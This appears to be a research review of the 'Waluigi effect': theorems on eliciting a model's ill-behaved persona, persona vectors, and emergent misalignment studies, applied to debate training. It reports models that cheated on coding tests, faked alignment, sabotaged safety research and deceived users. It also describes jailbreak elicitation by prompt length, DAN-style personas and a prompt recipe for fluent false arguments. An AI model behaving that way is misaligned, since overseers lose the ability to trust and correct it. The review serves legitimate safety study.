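| Weight of the ill-behaved part | Sentences needed if β = 2 | Sentences needed if β = 10 |
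|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 14 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 17 | 4 |

When β is 2, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer means a hostile user needs only about three and a half more sentences to produce it. This matters for the survival claim. In the earlier simplified version of RLHF, a character that misbehaves 5% of the time keeps 0.6% of its original weight after 100 training conversations. By this formula, a hostile user can offset that reduction with fewer than three extra sentences. Only removing the behaviour completely, so that α is zero, would prevent the user from producing it.

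The change can also be sudden. If the ill-behaved part never gives a good reply, the share of good replies after n sentences of a suitable prompt is at most

1 / (1 + e^(βn − log 1/α))

With β = 2 and α at one in a million, the limit is 98% after five sentences, 45% after seven and under 2% after nine. To a user, the model would seem safe and then collapse, although its odds had been changing at a steady rate.

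### How far this supports the Waluigi effect

The theorem applies to any behaviour that the model shows with some probability and that is distinct enough from its other behaviour. If talking like a pirate meets these conditions, a prompt can bring it out in the same way. The proof does not show that the opposite of a trained character is easier to reach than other characters.

The conditions also limit the theorem to characters who misbehave openly. They exclude the character Nardo worried about most, a disguised Waluigi who behaves well until something triggers him. After some prompts his average score is not negative, and while he imitates Luigi perfectly, β is zero because his sentences provide no evidence about which of them is speaking.

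Wolf and colleagues' result for conversations is nearly the reverse of the drift claim. In their model, an aligned character's good replies tend to keep it in place, and the pressure towards bad behaviour comes from the user. When the model refuses a bad request, the refusal joins the text as evidence for the well-behaved part, which the user then has to outweigh. The length of user messages guaranteed to be enough therefore grows with the length of the model's replies. A fixed prompt that describes good behaviour helps in the same way, and the length needed to overcome it grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

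To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements showing a bad behaviour. This copy stood in for the ill-behaved part of the model, since there is no natural way to extract that part itself. They gave text written by the copy to the ordinary chat model and classified each reply by hand, based on its first sentence. They tested two behaviours. For one of them, disagreeableness, they estimated that the model would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and the result was close. A standard prompt describing good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

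This shows that a few sentences can be enough, but a model that only continued the pattern in its prompt would give similar results. Wolf and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could separate good statements from bad ones using the model's internal activity, with about 95% average accuracy across 100 behaviours. The model evidently represents the difference, but it could do so without its output being a mixture of a good speaker and a bad one.

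### The suggestion about RLHF

The theorem does not compare a model before and after training, so it does not test the claim that training a model towards a behaviour makes the opposite easier to elicit. To make that comparison, Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 13B without RLHF. They estimated β at between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat version. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinguishable, and so perhaps easier to elicit with a prompt.

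Whether it becomes easier depends on the size of both changes. Leaving aside the terms for accuracy, the prompt needs log(1/α)/β sentences. If RLHF makes β five times larger, the prompt gets shorter only when the new α is greater than the fifth power of the old one. Suppose the ill-behaved part had a weight of 1 in 100 before RLHF. A shorter prompt would be enough after RLHF as long as the weight stayed above 1 in 10 billion. RLHF could therefore make bad behaviour a million times rarer in normal use and still shorten the prompt needed to elicit it.

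That would be a real version of the claim that the inverse is easy to reach, but the experiment does not show that it happened. The base model was already giving bad replies after one sentence, when the chat model was still giving only good ones. Wolf and colleagues also say that pretrained models take little effort to provoke. The estimates of β aren't fully comparable, because the text for the chat model used the markers that separate turns in a conversation, while the text for the base model used plain line breaks. Wolf and colleagues leave the suggestion as an open conjecture.

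The formula also helps to show how much harm leakage from debate training would do. Suppose practice on the false side gives the dishonest part of a model four times as much weight in ordinary use. If lies were rare to begin with, they would become about four times as common. The number of sentences a hostile user needs to jailbreak the model would fall by only log 4 / β, or 0.7 when β is 2. Leakage of this size would do much more harm to everyday reliability than to jailbreak resistance.

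### Characters combined by multiplication

Lee and colleagues address the cheap-inverse claim more directly, but they replace the mixture formula with a different rule. Each character i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as possible next tokens, and has a weight λᵢ. The weights sum to one. The model's own distribution is

P(o) = (1/Z) × Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^λᵢ

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is logarithmic pooling, so called because it averages the logarithms of the characters' probabilities. The mixture formula averages the probabilities themselves, which is linear pooling.

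In the earlier example of an honest character and a liar, linear pooling gives a false answer 10.5% of the time and logarithmic pooling 6.9%. Linear pooling works like picking one character at random to speak. Logarithmic pooling is more like a compromise, in which a character that gives an outcome almost no probability can nearly veto it.

Lee and colleagues chose logarithmic pooling for a technical reason. The last layer of a language model produces a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If several parts of the network contribute to the scores, adding their contributions amounts to logarithmic pooling. Lee and colleagues also ask when characters benefit from being combined. A character benefits if the pool's outcomes have a higher average log-probability under the character's own distribution than the outcomes it would produce alone. Logarithmic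 pooling can benefit all the characters if there are at least three possible outcomes, whereas under linear pooling no character can benefit without another losing.

To compare characters, Lee and colleagues define a centred log profile,

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E[log Pᵢ]

where E is the average over outcomes drawn from the whole model, P. The profile is positive for outcomes that the character favours and negative for those it disfavours. The inner product of two profiles is

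⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = Σ P(o) vᵢ(o) vⱼ(o)

summed over all outcomes, and the length of a profile, ‖v‖, is the square root of its inner product with itself. A component is anti-aligned with Luigi if its inner product with his profile is negative, and aligned if the inner product is zero or positive. A uniform component, which gives every outcome the same probability, has a profile of zero. It therefore counts as aligned, though it pushes in no direction.

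### The theorem on Waluigi's weight

Small changes in the weights alter the model's behaviour approximately as follows:

log(P′(o)/P(o)) ≈ Σᵢ Δλᵢ vᵢ(o)

P′ is the model after the change, and Δλᵢ is the change in the weight of character i. Raising Luigi's weight therefore shifts the model's behaviour toward his profile. If the behaviour has to stay almost the same, something else must offset that shift. Theorem 19 in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* quantifies this.

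Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, while the overall change in behaviour, log(P′/P), may have a length of at most ε. Then

Σ (Δλᵢ)⁺ |⟨vᵢ, v_L⟩| ≥ δ‖v_L‖² − (ε + ‖r‖)‖v_L‖ − Σ (Δλⱼ)⁻ ⟨vⱼ, v_L⟩

Here v_L is Luigi's profile and r is the approximation error, which is negligible for small changes. The sum on the left counts only increases in weight among the anti-aligned components, and the sum on the right counts only decreases among the aligned ones. The anti-aligned components must offset whatever part of Luigi's push remains after accounting for the permitted change in behaviour and any weight the aligned components lose.

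For example, let Luigi's profile have length 1, let Waluigi's be −0.8 times Luigi's, and let a third component be uniform. Suppose Luigi's weight rises by 0.10, but behaviour is allowed to move by at most 0.02. Waluigi must then cancel at least 0.08 of the push. Each unit of Waluigi's weight cancels 0.8, so Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10. Because the weights must sum to one, the uniform component loses at least 0.20.

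The effect on answers is easier to see with three possible outcomes: a true, an evasive or a false answer. With profiles of these lengths, Luigi can be a character who answers truthfully 72% of the time and falsely 6% of the time, and Waluigi one who answers truthfully 9% of the time and falsely 66%. The starting weights in the table are invented, and chosen so that the three outcomes are equally likely at the start.

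| Change in weights | Luigi | Waluigi | Uniform | True | Evasive | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Luigi and Waluigi each gain 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 34.2% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Luigi gains 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 34.2% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Luigi gains 0.10 from the uniform part | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 37.5% | 33.2% | 29.3% |
| Luigi gains 0.10 from Waluigi | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 40.9% | 32.8% | 26.3% |

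### Where the compensation comes from

Waluigi's weight rises in this example only because the model's behaviour has to stay almost fixed, whereas alignment training is meant to change behaviour. A developer who wants more true answers would prefer either of the last two rows, where Waluigi's weight stays the same or falls. Once the model's behaviour may change by 0.10, the theorem no longer requires Waluigi's weight to rise.

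Even with the strict limit of 0.02, there is no evident reason why training would strengthen Waluigi. Raising Luigi's weight by 0.02 at the expense of the uniform part gives exactly the same answers as raising both characters' weights by 0.10. Reward depends on what the model writes, so it is the same for both sets of weights. The theorem assumes that Luigi's weight rises more than the change in behaviour requires, and the increase in Waluigi's weight follows from that assumption.

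Lee and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the change. One is that developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting model during fine-tuning, to preserve its abilities. For small changes, a KL budget of B allows a movement of about √(2B), so the limit of 0.02 corresponds to a budget of 0.0002 nats, and a movement of 0.10 corresponds to 0.005 nats. Such a budget restricts training, but training can use all of it to make the model behave better.

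Their other reason concerns the benefit that characters get from being combined. They prove that if all the characters in a pool benefit, any sufficiently similar model can also be divided into characters who all benefit. This doesn't show that a larger change would end the shared benefit, or that training tends to preserve it. The proof also adjusts the characters and keeps their weights fixed, the reverse of Theorem 19, so a model could reach nearby behaviour this way without any increase in Waluigi's weight.

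A drop in another good character's weight can also offset Luigi's gain. Suppose the pool contains a second well-behaved character whose profile is 0.8 times Luigi's. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and this character's falls by 0.10, behaviour moves by 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, which is within the limit. The weights still sum to one, and Waluigi's weight stays the same. Something like this could easily happen in practice if training replaces a generally helpful character with a more specific one.

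Lee and colleagues also state a special case, in which Waluigi is the only anti-aligned component and no aligned component loses weight. Waluigi's weight must then rise if ε and the approximation error are small enough. As written, these conditions contradict each other. If Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, some other component must lose it, and every other component counts as aligned, including the uniform part in the example, whose inner product with Luigi is zero. Letting neutral components lose weight would repair the special case without affecting the general inequality, because their inner products are zero. Without a neutral component, the added weight would have to come from characters that resemble Luigi, so Waluigi's weight would not need to rise as much.

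### Hidden weight and elicitation

In the example, Waluigi's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while false answers fall slightly. This would make lying easier to elicit, as the Waluigi effect predicts, only if a prompt weakened Luigi more than Waluigi. If a prompt removed Luigi completely and scaled the other weights up to sum to one, the model would give false answers 53% of the time with the starting weights and 62% with the compensated ones.

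The theorem doesn't establish this step, because Lee and colleagues analyse a model at a single moment and do not derive how prompts change the weights. The same behaviour can also come from many sets of characters, so the hidden weight has no definite value unless something in the network fixes it. A researcher would need to find Luigi's and Waluigi's contributions inside a trained model and check whether a prompt can switch off one of them.

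Lee and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline, not a claim about the mechanism inside any particular model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for directions in the probability model, which need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona. They are less cautious elsewhere. In the abstract, they write that eliciting a benevolent persona "induces an antagonistic counterpart", and they call the Waluigi effect an empirical phenomenon, citing Nardo's post, which reported no measurements.

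### Bringing out the inverse in order to suppress it

In Theorem 21, Lee and colleagues argue that a developer can reduce bad behaviour more by deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him than by reinforcing Luigi alone. Their argument is geometric, whereas *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) is an experimental study of the related idea that eliciting a trait during training can suppress it when people later use the model.

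Let A be a set of bad outcomes with probability P(A), and let g be 1 − P(A) for outcomes in A and −P(A) for all others. A small change in behaviour shifts P(A) by approximately the inner product of that change with g, so the change that reduces P(A) most would point directly away from g. But Lee and colleagues assume that training can move the model only in directions made up of its existing characters' profiles. If the size of the change is limited to ε, the greatest possible reduction is ε times the length of the part of g that lies in those directions. Bringing out a new character adds a direction, which may lengthen that part of g and allow a larger reduction.

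In the example with three outcomes, Luigi, Waluigi and the uniform component allow training to move in only one direction, exchanging false answers for true ones. With a limit of 0.02, this can reduce false answers by about 0.82 percentage points. Adding a character with an independent profile lets training also change the share of evasive answers, which raises the reduction to about 0.94 points.

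The Waluigi in this example cannot add a new direction because his profile is a multiple of Luigi's, so pushing away from him is the same as pushing towards Luigi. The appendix version of Theorem 21 requires the new character to add a direction that the existing ones lack, a condition the main statement omits. That direction must also have some correlation with the bad outcomes. Any new character that meets both conditions gives an advantage, even a well-behaved one, but an exact opposite does not. The theorem shows the value of having more ways to adjust a model, which isn't specific to inverse characters.

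The calculation also assumes that bringing out the new character uses none of the budget. Both strategies start from the same model with the same budget, but training a model to produce bad outcomes would change its behaviour and might use up much of the budget before suppression began. A real network also has many adjustable weights, so a developer can penalise false answers directly without first creating a character who gives them.

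### Whether debate suppresses what it brings out

Debate with assigned sides resembles the first half of this remedy. It gets the model to argue for false answers, which a developer could then train it not to do. But debate training penalises false arguments only when they lose, and rewards them when they win. When each side's results are compared with that side's own average, the false side's wins and losses carry equal total weight, so training promotes convincing falsehoods as strongly as it suppresses unconvincing ones. In the terms of Theorem 21, the set of bad outcomes doesn't shrink as a whole, and the most harmful outcomes in it become more likely.

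Debate comes closer to suppression when the players choose their own answers. If a false answer wins three times in ten and a true one wins seven, false answers score below the player's average, and training makes the player less likely to choose them. This works only if the judge is right more often than not.

A developer who assigns sides could add the missing half in a separate stage that penalises every false answer the model gives outside debate. Penalising every speech that argues for a false answer within the debates would be more direct, but it would also weaken the opponent that the honest debater learns from. It is unclear whether the earlier debates would help the separate stage, since a pretrained model can already argue for false answers and the direction that Theorem 21 requires may have been available from the start.

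## What experiments on personas found, from 2023 to 2026

The two mathematical versions describe characters that nobody has located in a real network. Experimenters have instead looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, and have trained models to behave badly on narrow tasks. Most of this work bears on the leakage claim, because the experimenters train a bad behaviour and measure how far it spreads. Only a few studies come close to testing the cheap-inverse claim, by training a good behaviour and looking for the bad one.

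### Directions that raise or lower a trait

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted the 2025 method to base models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

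To build a vector for evil, an experimenter prompts a model for evil replies and then for harmless ones. A second model scores the replies, and the experimenter discards any that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets:

v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

The experimenter can then steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it generates a reply. Adding v makes the replies more evil and subtracting it makes them less so. In one test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, steering raised a base model's average evil score from 1.5 out of 100 to about 13.

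Researchers have found similar directions for honesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction. It uses its own deception direction to detect deliberately false answers and to steer models away from them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extracts an honesty direction by comparing a model under an aligned prompt with the same model under a malicious one, to try to restore honest answers under the malicious prompt.

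Dishonesty seems fairly easy to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception, hallucination and power-seeking were among the most steerable behaviours it tested, while formatting rules such as starting every sentence with a vowel often failed. But a steering vector found in one setting may not work in another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that their effect dropped significantly when models summarised text or wrote emails. A vector for lying in debates might therefore have little effect on lying in ordinary conversation.

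A direction that works both ways shows that the model represents both ends of a trait. Any difference between two averages can be reversed with a minus sign, including a vector for pirate speech, and the experimenter chooses the opposite by writing the second prompt. Reversing the direction therefore doesn't show that training towards one end made the other easier to reach, as the Waluigi effect predicts. For that, the push needed to reach the other end would have to be smaller after training than before.

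The timing of these directions also counts against the claim. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, long before any assistant training, and they could still steer the finished chatbot. This supports the objection that a model already represents familiar traits and their opposites before post-training begins.

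### The same trait before and after post-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared the effect of a push at different stages of training. They took vectors from the base model and applied them, at a constant relative strength, to the base model and three later versions. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The second had gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The third had also gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

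After supervised fine-tuning, the pushes towards evil and humour both had larger effects than they had on the base model. Humour is the unrelated trait in the proposed test of how easily traits can be elicited, because there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would have targeted its opposite. The humour result therefore suggests that the model had become easier to steer in general, rather than only towards the opposite of what it was trained to be. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suspect that traits are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models.

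The effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors then fell after DPO, the stage that introduced preferences against harmful replies. If training against a trait made it easier to elicit, the effect should have grown at this stage. The final stage reduced the effect only slightly further. In a second model, Apertus 8B, post-training suppressed most traits less, but evil vectors taken from the model before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chatbot.

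This is the most direct evidence here against the claim that a persona's inverse is easy to reach, though it covers only four traits and one way of eliciting them. A steering vector from the base model may also fit the finished model less well, in which case one taken from the finished model would need a smaller push. And the trait might be easier to reach with prompts even if it is harder to reach with a steering vector.

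The results fit a weak version of the survival claim, because post-training reduced the traits without erasing their directions. The ability to express evil when pushed survived, but that is different from having a disguised character who behaves well only while someone is watching.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used prompts to test 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. In each trial, the model read a short account, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The experimenters wrote the model's first verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

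Yielding is measured here as how much more often a model abandons its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after developers began mixing instructions into the pretraining data. Post-training then lowered it in one version of the model and raised it in another, by about 0.15 at most. In Apertus 8B, supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 models, the typical change from the base model to the released one was 0.11, in either direction.

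A chatbot that drops a correct answer under pressure resembles the careless speaker, one of the possible opposites of a truthful character. If post-training reliably made that opposite easier to elicit, yielding should have increased in most models, but it did not. The comparison is indirect because not all developers trained against sycophancy, and some of their training may have rewarded it.

Huang and Cai also found that an average can hide a large change in which questions a model yields on. They predicted each released model's pattern of yielding across 240 questions, after allowing for the verdicts it dropped without pressure. In six models that shared a base with others, the model's own DPO checkpoint accounted for 85% to 98% of the remaining variation in responses to an opposing opinion. The base model accounted for at most 15%, and the most predictive sibling trained from the same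 base accounted for at most 44%. A developer could train a model by debate, see no change in its average rate of yielding, and still have made it unreliable on questions it used to handle well.

### Text that a model saw only with a penalty

Training a model against a behaviour might also teach it that behaviour. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with Pythia-160M, a small base model, and 2,560 random passwords. Each password had 16 tokens from a set of 26, so the model could not have learned them beforehand.

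Roger first used a separate set of random passwords to teach the model what passwords look like. He then used DPO to make 2,560 new passwords very improbable after the word "regular", which the model could only do by memorising them. Finally, he kept this penalty and also trained the model to produce 95% of the passwords after the word "reverse". The model was never rewarded for producing the other 128. These would become more probable after "reverse" only if the model had learned a general rule of outputting whatever it was supposed to avoid.

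The model learned such a rule to a small extent. Across eight runs, the probability of each correct token in the unrewarded passwords was on average 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. Over 16 tokens, this makes a whole password roughly seven times as likely, but the chance of guessing one by luck is about one in 4 × 10²², so the model was still extremely unlikely to recite one. The effect disappeared as training continued. It appeared only when Roger froze the second half of the network while the model memorised the passwords, only in some models, and only when fewer than a quarter of the passwords were in the unrewarded group.

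In a post about the experiment, *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively reinforced text*, Roger wrote that the experiment is not evidence for the Waluigi effect. The model could only have learned the passwords from penalised text, whereas the Waluigi effect concerns behaviour that a model learns in pretraining. Roger also argued that jailbreaks probably don't show learning from penalised text, since the pretrained model could already write the forbidden text.

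The experiment is still relevant to debate because the rewarded 95% gave the model its only reason to connect the word "reverse" with forbidden text. Debate with assigned sides could teach a similar connection. If a developer penalises certain falsehoods in ordinary use and then rewards the model for defending other falsehoods when a prompt assigns them, the model might learn to produce penalised material on request. Roger's small and fragile effect shows that this is possible in principle, but gives little reason to expect it in practice.

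### Bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow task

The evidence for leakage is much stronger. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

A control experiment used the same insecure code to train a model, but the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. This largely prevented the broad misalignment, so the code alone didn't cause the harm. Someone who gives a user flawed code without saying so seems malicious or careless, but someone who gives it to a teacher who requested it seems helpful.

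Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which matters for debate because a judge is more likely to reward a subtle error.

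Wang and colleagues found the same effect with reinforcement learning, which debate training also uses. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for incorrect answers. A reward contains far less information than a full example answer, so they concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because pretraining has already produced a representation of it. This resembles the description-length argument, except that the short description came from rewarding bad answers and did not require training a good character first.

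In their reasoning, these models sometimes named the character they were playing, such as "AntiGPT", DAN or a "bad boy persona". AntiGPT is an inverse character at least in name, and is perhaps the closest thing in these experiments to a Waluigi. Its appearance may only show that the model had read about such characters, since DAN at least was already a well-known jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked ten that made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Several others responded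 to sarcasm, and one to joking descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

Adding the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while adding a satire feature did produce factual errors. This supports the objection that a good assistant has no single opposite. A model that practises arguing for false answers in debate might become less accurate without becoming malicious, and a test for malice would not detect this.

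The share of bad data matters too. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. In an assigned-side debate, half of the speeches defend a false answer, a share between these two figures. The comparison is loose, because the examples of bad advice contained no instruction to defend anything and debate training penalises false speeches that lose. But it suggests that debate training would include enough practice at defending false answers to matter.

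Their tests also missed some changes inside the network. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, though the model still scored zero for misalignment. A developer could check for this after debate training, but a more active feature doesn't prove that the model has a hidden character that will act when it gets the chance. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. This is evidence against the idea that the bad character is a state that models enter and cannot leave.

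### When models learn to cheat for reward

A debater who wins by misleading the judge exploits an error in the reward, so the closest comparison is with models that learn to cheat on coding tasks. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained this way scored zero on their main test of misalignment but deceived users and undermined oversight more often. MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic (2025) found a wider effect. Their models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks and then pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

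Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the Anthropic result with an openly available setup. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described some ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They were then more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, including one in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Models trained on a version of the task without the flaws showed no such change.

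This makes leakage from debate plausible, particularly if debaters win by inventing quotations. But the coding models cheated on a task they were supposed to solve, while a debater who argues for an assigned answer is following instructions. The teaching control suggests that this difference could determine whether leakage occurs.

### Whether a prompt can contain the spread

*Inoculation Prompting* turned the idea behind the teaching control into a method. Before fine-tuning, the experimenters added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, and they removed it afterwards. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

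The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread of misalignment from three datasets, although the model still learned the narrow task. The explanation in *Inoculation Prompting* is that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

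Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, examined this explanation by training Qwen2.5 7B on evil answers. The model's evil score reached about 92 out of 100 without an inoculation prompt, but only 32 with a prompt drawn at random from three that asked for evil. Neutral prompts left the score at 95% of its level without a prompt. The evil prompts also lowered the model's average prediction error on the training text from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral ones raised it to 3.83. These results fit the idea that a good inoculation prompt explains the bad answers in advance.

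The evil prompts also weakened the part of the training signal that pushed activations along the evil vector. This cannot be how they protected the model, because they worked just as well when Grant and colleagues removed that part altogether. The protection also depended partly on context. Most of the remaining evil disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training, which means the model had partly learned to be evil only in circumstances like those of its training.

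In a debate, the instruction "you are assigned answer B" might act as an inoculation prompt, because it gives a reason for defending B that doesn't require the speaker to be dishonest, much as a request for teaching material gives a reason for writing insecure code. Jose and Stastny found that inoculation can work with reinforcement learning. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, their models still cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that another replication, by Golechha and co-authors, found no measurable benefit.

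None of these experiments used a debate prompt, and the wording could matter a great deal. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented the spread, but a very similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. The prompt "You are assigned answer B" doesn't mention that B may be false, so an instruction to make the best case for B even if it is wrong would describe the behaviour more accurately. Neither prompt calls for invented quotations, so training could still lead the model to associate fabrication with a dishonest speaker. A developer could add permission to fabricate, but that would probably encourage debaters to do it.

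Teaching the model beforehand that debaters often argue for answers they don't believe would not be enough either. Jose and Stastny tried something similar with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The same technique worked when it linked cheating to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but could not override the existing one between cheating and bad character.

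Even after successful inoculation, a prompt can sometimes bring the behaviour back. Some models inoculated against the effects of insecure code became broadly misaligned when a prompt told them that they write insecure code, although that prompt didn't ask for malice and hadn't appeared in training. In debate training, inoculation might similarly keep dishonesty from spreading to other contexts but leave a narrower problem, in which the model is honest until asked to defend a position.

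### Sharply and loosely specified characters

The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah could also explain these results. If post-training selects one of the many characters that the network learned to play in pretraining, further training on insecure code is new evidence about who that character is. The teaching control changes what the code implies about the character, so the character stays much the same. The early appearance of persona vectors supports this account's claim about pretraining.

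The account also explains a result from training on harmless answers. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. Answers that express unpopular tastes are unlike the usual assistant's and may suggest a speaker who differs from it in other ways. The argument that a good character is easy to invert once specified adds little here, because no one had specified a good character.

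If models work like this, a loosely specified character could be more dangerous than a precisely specified one. Suppose training so far has left a 10% weight on a reckless assistant, and a new batch of examples is 100 times as likely to come from that assistant as from a careful one. That weight then rises to about 92%. If developers had specified the careful assistant more precisely, leaving only 0.1% on the reckless one, the same examples would raise it to about 9%. Nardo would reply that precise specification removes open villains but not disguised ones, so the two views differ on which model should be easier to corrupt.

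Wang and colleagues trained both the ordinary, safety-trained versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini and "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI had not taught to refuse harmful requests. If safety training made the opposite behavior easier to bring out, the safety-trained versions should have become misaligned more readily. Safety training made no meaningful difference under supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers, and under reinforcement learning the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

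Both results count against the claim that a specified character is easy to invert, and the second fits the view that loosely specified characters go wrong more easily. The comparison is imperfect, since helpful-only models were also trained, with rewards for answering every request. The GPT-4o version already scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow faults. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own attempts. The safety-trained model may have changed more slowly only because it produced fewer harmful replies for the reward to reinforce. The experiment measured how far the effects of bad training spread, so the safety-trained model might still be easier to push into harmful behaviour with a clever prompt.

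## What happened when models were trained to debate, from 2024 to 2026

In the persona experiments, researchers trained models on insecure code, wrong advice and faulty tests. Other researchers have trained models to debate, usually to test whether debating makes a judge's verdicts or the model's own answers more accurate. Their results show a good deal about which habits a model learns from arguing the false side, but hardly anything about whether it keeps them in other settings.

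### Debaters who gave themselves away

In 2024, Khan and co-authors ran debates between language models without training the models. Two debaters defended assigned answers to a question about a short story that the judge could not read. To make the debaters more persuasive, the team used stronger models, picked the best of many speeches, or had a model criticise and revise its drafts. Both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive.

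Some debaters arguing for the wrong answer admitted or hinted that it was wrong, which Khan and co-authors called self-defeating behaviour. Developers had trained most of these models not to deceive, so the truth may have looked easier to defend than it would be against a model willing to lie.

In a small course project in spring 2024, GPT-4 had to defend wrong answers to abstract algebra questions. It usually revealed that they were wrong, even when the prompt told it to keep to its assigned answer. To prevent this, the project split the task into four prompts. GPT-4 first answered the question as well as it could, then suggested mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, then described one of them in detail, and finally wrote a complete solution containing that mistake, in the manner of a confident student. This removed almost all of the self-defeating answers.

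A few lines of prompting, with no training, were therefore enough to get a fluent false argument from GPT-4. The project did not compare GPT-4 with its base model, so it can't show whether honesty training made such arguments easier to get. The prompts also asked GPT-4 only to write out a student's mistake, not to deceive anyone. That is an ordinary teaching task, like the request for insecure code that largely prevented emergent misalignment. But GPT-4 worked out its own answer before it wrote the wrong one, which a consistent liar must also be able to do.

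Rewarding models for winning can also train them not to concede, because conceding loses debates. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic earned reward when the judge rejected the solver's answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end.

### Self-play on both sides of a question

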